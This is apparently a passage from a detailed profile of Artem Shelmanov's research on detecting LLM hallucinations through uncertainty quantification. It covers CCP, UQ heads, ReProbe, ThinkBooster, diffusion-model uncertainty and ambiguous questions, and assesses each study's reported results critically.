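CCP came first in every row, usually by four to seven points, but its one-point leads for Yi and GPT-4 are well within the margin of error. It also came first in the later benchmark, which used new biographies and GPT-4 as the checker, except in Chinese, where asking the model did equally well.

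The absolute scores are less impressive, particularly for the two OpenAI models, the strongest in the test. OpenAI's interface showed only five alternatives per word, which limits CCP. GPT-4 also made few errors to find, since only about 15 of the 200 claims that people checked were false. The test offers little evidence that CCP works on strong models.

In a human evaluation of 100 claims generated by Vicuna, CCP scored 78 and FactScore 72, although only FactScore had access to Wikipedia. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are competitive with fact-checking against outside sources. That seems plausible, but only about 30 of these claims were false, so the six-point gap could be chance. The sample also seems to have been easy for CCP. When FactScore's labels replaced the human ones, CCP scored 74 on the same 100 claims, compared with 66 on the full set of 3,617.

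CCP adds little computing time once the claims are ready. Producing and scoring 100 biographies took 20.1 seconds with CCP, or 19.1 with a smaller NLI model, compared with 18.5 for sequence probability. These times exclude splitting the text into claims, for which the team paid to use OpenAI's models. In MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024), Shelmanov acknowledged that the method was not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

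A model can also be confident and wrong, which is a more basic limit. Vicuna's false claim that Van Gogh was a pastor had an uncertainty of only 0.14, while its true claim that Heisenberg directed a Max Planck Institute had the maximum of 1. Nakov told MBZUAI that the method can miss inaccurate claims because it relies on the model's internal knowledge while the world keeps changing. A model that learned the name of a prime minister who has since left office might repeat it with too little uncertainty for CCP to detect. Nakov called this "a different kind of problem", but users still get a false statement without a warning, and catching it requires an outside source.

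### Vikhr and M4

Shelmanov helped build the Russian model in the biography test. In *Vikhr*, Nikolich, Korolev and colleagues (2024) adapted Mistral 7B, an open model trained mainly on English, to Russian. They did this partly to give researchers access, since the strongest Russian models were closed and methods such as CCP need a model's token probabilities.

English-oriented models split Russian words into many small tokens, which makes them slow. A new vocabulary cut the Russian for "Machine learning changes the world" from 13 tokens to 7. The team then trained the whole model on 11 billion tokens of Russian text, followed by sets of instructions and answers. Training on Russian text alone damaged the model's reasoning, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. In a trial on Russian inference questions, the penalty raised accuracy from 34%, about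 the level of guessing among three options, to 45%. The evidence that Vikhr writes better Russian than Mistral is weaker, consisting of sample texts in which Mistral mixes in English words.

*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) addresses whether a machine wrote a text, regardless of whether the text is true. Shelmanov was a co-author and Nakov the last author. Its dataset contains about 148,000 texts in seven languages, some written by people and others generated by six LLMs. The paper won the Best Resource Paper award at EACL in 2024.

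Detectors did extremely well on topics and models they had been trained on. One reached 99.6% accuracy on Reddit answers, compared with 77% for human judges. Detectors often failed on unfamiliar topics or models, usually by labeling machine text as human. One trained on Wikipedia articles performed close to chance on Reddit answers by the same LLM. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught fewer than 8% of one LLM's texts in every English collection. A teacher using such a tool could not safely treat a "human" label as evidence that a person wrote the text.

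### Can hallucinations be prevented?

In August 2024, Shelmanov told MBZUAI that, according to theoretical analyses, it is "mathematically impossible" to prevent hallucinations in all cases because of how developers design and train LLMs. He didn't name the analyses, but two were available by then.

The CCP paper cites Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated if, roughly, its probabilities match how often things are true. Training a model to predict text well pushes it towards calibration. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated model will invent facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of them that appear only once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors.

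Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every LLM is wrong about at least one question. They number all possible LLMs and a list of questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something the LLM with the same number does not say. The proof is sound, but it gives little indication of how often a real model will be wrong about questions people actually ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that enough good training data can make such errors as rare as one likes.

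In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and a colleague (2025) argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and responds "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's 2023 result, which requires a kind of calibration that such a program lacks.

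"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that LLMs keep guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains by guessing. The paper proposes penalties for wrong answers and instructions that state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

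Shelmanov's statement holds up if it refers to conventionally trained models or to models that must attempt every question, but it would be too strong as a claim about every possible language model. The reply also strengthens the case for his research, because a useful model has to abstain on the right questions, which requires a reliable estimate of when it is likely to be wrong.

In the abstract of his May 2024 talk, Shelmanov also claimed that hallucination is "another important problem", separate from the one that researchers address by aligning models through fine-tuning. The two problems are harder to separate if Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar point about fine-tuning, arguing that rewards that favour confident, detailed answers over accurate ones make a model more likely to fabricate. Better fine-tuning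 could then prevent some of the errors that UQ is meant to catch. For the errors that remained, Shelmanov's team next tried UQ heads, small networks that learn to predict false claims from an LLM's internal signals.

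## MBZUAI, 2025–2026: trained detectors and checks on reasoning

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and most of the other methods in LM-Polygraph apply a fixed formula to an LLM's probabilities or to several of its answers. Each formula corrects for one or two of the reasons probability is a poor guide to truth. CCP, for example, discounts uncertainty about wording but does not account for how an early mistake can make later ones look probable.

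A trained detector is a small network that learns which of an LLM's internal signals tend to accompany false claims. Software first labels many claims from the LLM's output as true or false, and the network learns from these examples, so nobody has to work out in advance how to combine the signals. The labels cost money, and the detector may fail on text from outside its training domains.

### UQ heads

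*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced the UQ head, a small network that attaches to an LLM and estimates the chance that each claim the LLM makes is false. It takes the LLM's attention weights and logits as input. Attention weights set how much the LLM draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one, and logits are the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token.

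The head scores a claim in four steps:

1. For each token, the program collects the attention weights on the few tokens just before it (between one and five worked best) and the log-probabilities of the likeliest options.
2. It marks the tokens that belong to the claim, so that the head can read the whole text but judge one claim.
3. A transformer of one or two layers combines the signals across the text.
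4. The program averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a score from 0 to 1.

In the team's example, an LLM writes that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards, which is false, and a Golden Globe, which is true. The head gives the false claim a score of 0.91 and the true one 0.31. Adding the head doesn't change the LLM or the text it writes. Shelmanov and colleagues put the head's size at about 10 million parameters in their May 2025 preprint. The head adds 5% to the time an LLM takes to write, compared with 8.6% for CCP, although neither figure includes splitting the text into claims.

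For training data, the team had each LLM write 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split them into claims and marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge, at a cost of about $100 per LLM. Its labels were about 90% accurate in most languages and 83% in German. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so trained detectors may have gained a small advantage over CCP by learning its labelling patterns, including its mistakes.

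The table gives results for Mistral 7B in PR-AUC, which averages precision (here, the share of flagged claims that are false) over all levels of recall (the share of false claims that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. Flagging claims at random gives a score equal to the share of claims that are false, which differs between topics. Every trained detector was trained only on biographies.

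| Topic | Random | CCP | Best other trained detector | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.611 | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.468 | 0.487 |
| Films | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.466 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| Books | 0.110 | 0.167 | 0.315 | 0.395 |
| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
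| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.295 | 0.369 |

The head beat CCP on every topic and the best trained rival on all but landmarks, though its leads on cities and artworks are close to the margin of error. Its largest gain over other trained detectors was on films. Even there, its average precision of 0.47 means that, averaged over all levels of recall, more than half of the claims it flagged would be false alarms.

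The head had not been trained on these topics, but the task was familiar from training, since every question asked for encyclopaedic facts about well-known things. The head also beat untrained methods on two sets of short questions. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether it would help with translation or summarisation.

They also trained a head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and tested it in German, Chinese and Russian. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025) reports that it beat "other systems" by 13%, 10% and 9%, respectively. Those systems were untrained methods, and the scores in the published paper show leads of 15, 11 and 9 points over them. The leads over the best trained method were 6 points in German, 8 in Chinese and less than 1 in Russian. Shelmanov told MBZUAI that the result surprised the team, and suggested that hallucinations may leave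 similar patterns inside a model regardless of language.

### Attention or hidden states

Most earlier detectors of this kind used hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer of an LLM. Shelmanov told MBZUAI that a detector trained on them "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't". For example, it might learn that the LLM is unreliable about footballers, which wouldn't help it judge answers about landmarks. He suspected that attention would carry over better to new subjects.

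On biographies kept out of training, a head that used attention and logits scored 0.642, one that used hidden states scored 0.582, and one that used all three scored 0.589. Heads with access to hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas some without it had not overfit after ten. This comparison covers only biographies, so it can't show which signals work better on new topics. The closest test of that is the comparison with Factoscope, a rival detector that Shelmanov and colleagues rebuilt with their own network design but with hidden states and related signals as input. Factoscope trailed the UQ head on all seven new topics, by 0.02 to 0.12.

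### ReProbe

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al.), first posted in November 2025, applied the same design to reasoning. Shelmanov supervised the work jointly with Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zurich.

LLMs often solve hard problems in written steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Test-time scaling uses more computation while a model answers, usually to produce alternatives and choose among them. In best-of-N, the model writes several complete solutions and a scorer picks one. In beam search, the scorer compares candidates after every step and keeps only the most promising. The scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), a separate LLM trained to judge each step. PRMs typically have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A ReProbe has fewer than 10 million because it uses the internal signals of the LLM already solving the problem.

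For Qwen3-8B, the training data consisted of about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 maths problems. Either DeepSeek-R1, which is a larger model, or Qwen3-8B itself marked each step as right or wrong, with access to the correct final answer. Training took four GPU-hours. The cost of the labels is unclear, because Ni and colleagues give a total of $200 in one place and more than $2,000 for DeepSeek-R1's labels in another.

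The table shows PR-AUC for finding wrong steps. Both ReProbes learned from Qwen3-8B's own labels.

| Scorer | Maths | Planning and general knowledge | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Plain probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best PRM (7 billion parameters) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

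The PRM still did best on maths, which it was trained on. The hidden-state probe was also trained only on maths, but it had the best average because it did better on planning and general knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 graded the test, so copying the grader can't explain the lead of a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's labels.

These results count against Shelmanov's preference for attention, at least for reasoning. Hidden states beat attention and logits on maths, and by a similar margin on unfamiliar tasks, where he had expected attention to do better. One possible explanation is that false biographical claims depend heavily on whether the LLM has learned about the person, so a detector may memorise subjects, while a faulty deduction can look much the same in any subject. Another is that ReProbe's training set was larger. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the safest reading is that the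 better signal depends on the task.

Results on other models were mixed. With Qwen3-32B, the best PRM scored 0.613 and the probe 0.585. That gap comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the PRM scored 0.930 and the probe 0.535. On the other seven datasets, the probe was either ahead or about 0.01 behind.

Finding wrong steps is useful only if it leads to better answers. With a single attempt at each problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.8% across the eight datasets. Best-of-N raised this to 61.5% with the best PRM and 62.8% with the best ReProbe, which here used attention and logits. A perfect scorer would have reached 72.1%, so the probe achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. In beam search on seven datasets, the best ReProbe reached 76.6% and the best PRM 71.6%, but another ReProbe reached only 70.0%. For Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N with a ReProbe raised accuracy from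 52.8% to 60.6%. Plain probability, which requires almost no extra computation, did equally well, and the best PRM reached 63.0%.

Shelmanov told MBZUAI that heads with 10 to 20 million parameters could replace "massive reward models" with comparable performance. The Qwen3-8B results support this claim, but using both may be better for maths. Ni and colleagues found that combining a ReProbe's score with a PRM's worked better than using either alone on all three maths datasets.

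### ThinkBooster

By 2026 there were many ways to choose and score solutions, but researchers had tested them under different conditions, as they had earlier with UQ methods. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a free library, released in June, that combines nine search strategies with four kinds of scorer, including ReProbe. (Vladislav Smirnov, the first author, is not the Ivan Smirnov of Shelmanov's early papers.) The software can also run between an application and an LLM, so a developer can add test-time scaling by changing one web address.

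The team measured its effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a PRM as the scorer:

| Test | Single attempt | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 83.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 76.0% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| KernelBench (correct code for graphics chips) | 26% | 30% | Not tested |

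The gains are real but small. Beam search solved seven more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. Every alternative solution also takes computation, and beam search often did worse than best-of-N, or even a simple majority vote, while using far more computation. It gave the best results on maths only when a PRM did the scoring.

Uncertainty scores did best on programming. With Qwen3-8B on HumanEval+, the strongest combination used an uncertainty score and a strategy called MUR, which uses extra computation only on doubtful steps. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the PRM was trained mostly on maths and did not adapt well to code. They estimated computation in arithmetic operations and tokens, so the results don't show how much longer a user would wait.

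ThinkBooster also shares a limitation with UQ heads and ReProbes, because methods that read internal signals work only on models that people can run themselves. Companies that offer LLMs online rarely expose more than the text and perhaps some token probabilities, so outside developers can't attach a head to those models.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, fills in many at once and revises its guesses over several rounds, which can be faster than writing from left to right. This undermines most UQ methods, because there is no natural product of token probabilities to compute, and generating ten answers loses the gain in speed.

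In May 2026, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, proposed using the drafts that such a model produces anyway. Their method, D-CoCoA, adapts CoCoA, a 2025 method that Shelmanov co-wrote, which multiplies a probability-based score by a measure of disagreement between sampled answers. One version of D-CoCoA computes

uncertainty = (average of −log p for each token when the model fixes it) × (average difference in meaning between the drafts and the final text)

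The second factor would be high if the drafts of an answer named Sydney until the last round but the final text named Canberra. The team proved that, for a perfectly calibrated model and an ideal measure of meaning, the expected difference between the drafts and the final text can't exceed the model's training loss. This links unstable drafts to texts the model predicts poorly, but only experiments can show whether those texts are more often wrong.

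They tested four diffusion models on question answering, translation and summarisation. On one of them, LLaDA-1.5, CCP had an average prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.09, barely better than random. KLE, which compares the meanings of several answers, reached 0.36. D-CoCoA came within 2.3% of the strongest sampling methods on this model and added about a hundredth of the computing time. This comparison excludes the time needed to generate the original answer. If sampling adds ten times that time and D-CoCoA adds a tenth of it, the total falls from 11 times the generation time to 1.1 times, a tenfold saving.

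Trained detectors that used raw internal signals matched or beat KLE on most of the models, but training on the same kinds of task gave them an advantage. Lookback Lens, a detector built around attention patterns in ordinary LLMs, averaged 0.27 on LLaDA-1.5. A detector designed for one type of model may therefore need to be redesigned for another.

### Ambiguous questions

Nearly all these tests use questions with one right answer. In April 2026, several of Shelmanov's MBZUAI colleagues, including Panov and Nakov, examined what happens without that condition. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. An invented set in the same style would be:

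- One right answer: "Which side in the English Civil War supported Charles I?"
- Several right answers: "Name one of the two main sides in the English Civil War."
- Ambiguous: "Which side supported him?"

They ran 16 UQ methods on five LLMs through LM-Polygraph. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as right only if the LLM asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. The table gives average PRR for some of the methods.

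| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with ambiguous questions added | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| CoCoA (best version) | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

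All 16 methods lost accuracy in every harder setting. When a question has several right answers, uncertainty looks too high. A model that can name both sides in the war may give each a probability of 50%, which produces the same probability-based score as an even split between a right answer and a wrong one. With N equally good answers, that score rises to log N. Sampling methods have the same problem because they treat different correct answers as disagreement.

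Ambiguous questions make an LLM's uncertainty look too low. When it is unclear who "him" refers to, the LLM answers confidently based on one interpretation, and repeated answers may agree. A method that measures only uncertainty about the answer can't detect that the question was unclear.

Goloburda and colleagues argue that a single score can't separate these cases, which call for different responses. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up, one with several good answers can give any of them, and one with an unclear question should ask what the user means. Every method still scored well above random in their tests, with a PRR between 0.31 and 0.43 when all three types of question were present. They also cite a worse result from *The Illusion of Certainty*, first posted in November 2025. In that paper, Tim Tomov and three colleagues found that UQ methods can fall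 to near-random performance under aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge can't remove, and gave a theoretical explanation.

The 16 methods included three versions of CoCoA but not CCP, UQ heads or ReProbe. Goloburda and colleagues left out methods that read internal states because many users can't access those states. CCP might work better on questions with several right answers, since it ignores alternatives that don't contradict the claim. For example, "one side was the Royalists" does not contradict "one side was the Parliamentarians". CCP has no obvious way to handle ambiguous questions. UQ heads could learn to handle either problem only from suitable examples, and their training data consisted of requests for biographies.

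### Current role and public statements

Shelmanov leads the UQ team in Baldwin's group. He aims to make AI more usable in safety-critical areas such as healthcare and finance, and to improve systems that reason in many steps, such as LLM agents. The published tests do not closely resemble these uses. The UQ heads' main results concern encyclopaedic facts, and Smirnov and colleagues caution that the trade-off they measured between quality and computation may not hold for agents that use tools.

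Shelmanov, Panov, Baldwin and three others gave a tutorial on UQ for LLMs at ACL 2025 in Vienna, a leading conference on language processing. By December 2025 they had planned a second edition for AAAI 2026, a conference on AI in general. Shelmanov was also one of ten editors of the proceedings of UncertaiNLP 2025, a workshop on uncertainty in language processing.

Two of Shelmanov's former students still work closely with him. Ekaterina Fadeeva won a best thesis award for her master's work on UQ at HSE University and is now a doctoral student under Sachan at ETH Zurich. Artem Vazhentsev defended his thesis on the same subject at HSE with distinction, and the diffusion study lists him at MBZUAI.

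In the December 2025 interview, Shelmanov proposed that LLM products highlight passages likely to be unreliable, so users know what to check. He presented UQ as a complement to other safeguards, such as checking against outside sources. He takes no position in that interview or on his web page on AI regulation or on wider risks from AI, such as misuse or loss of human control.
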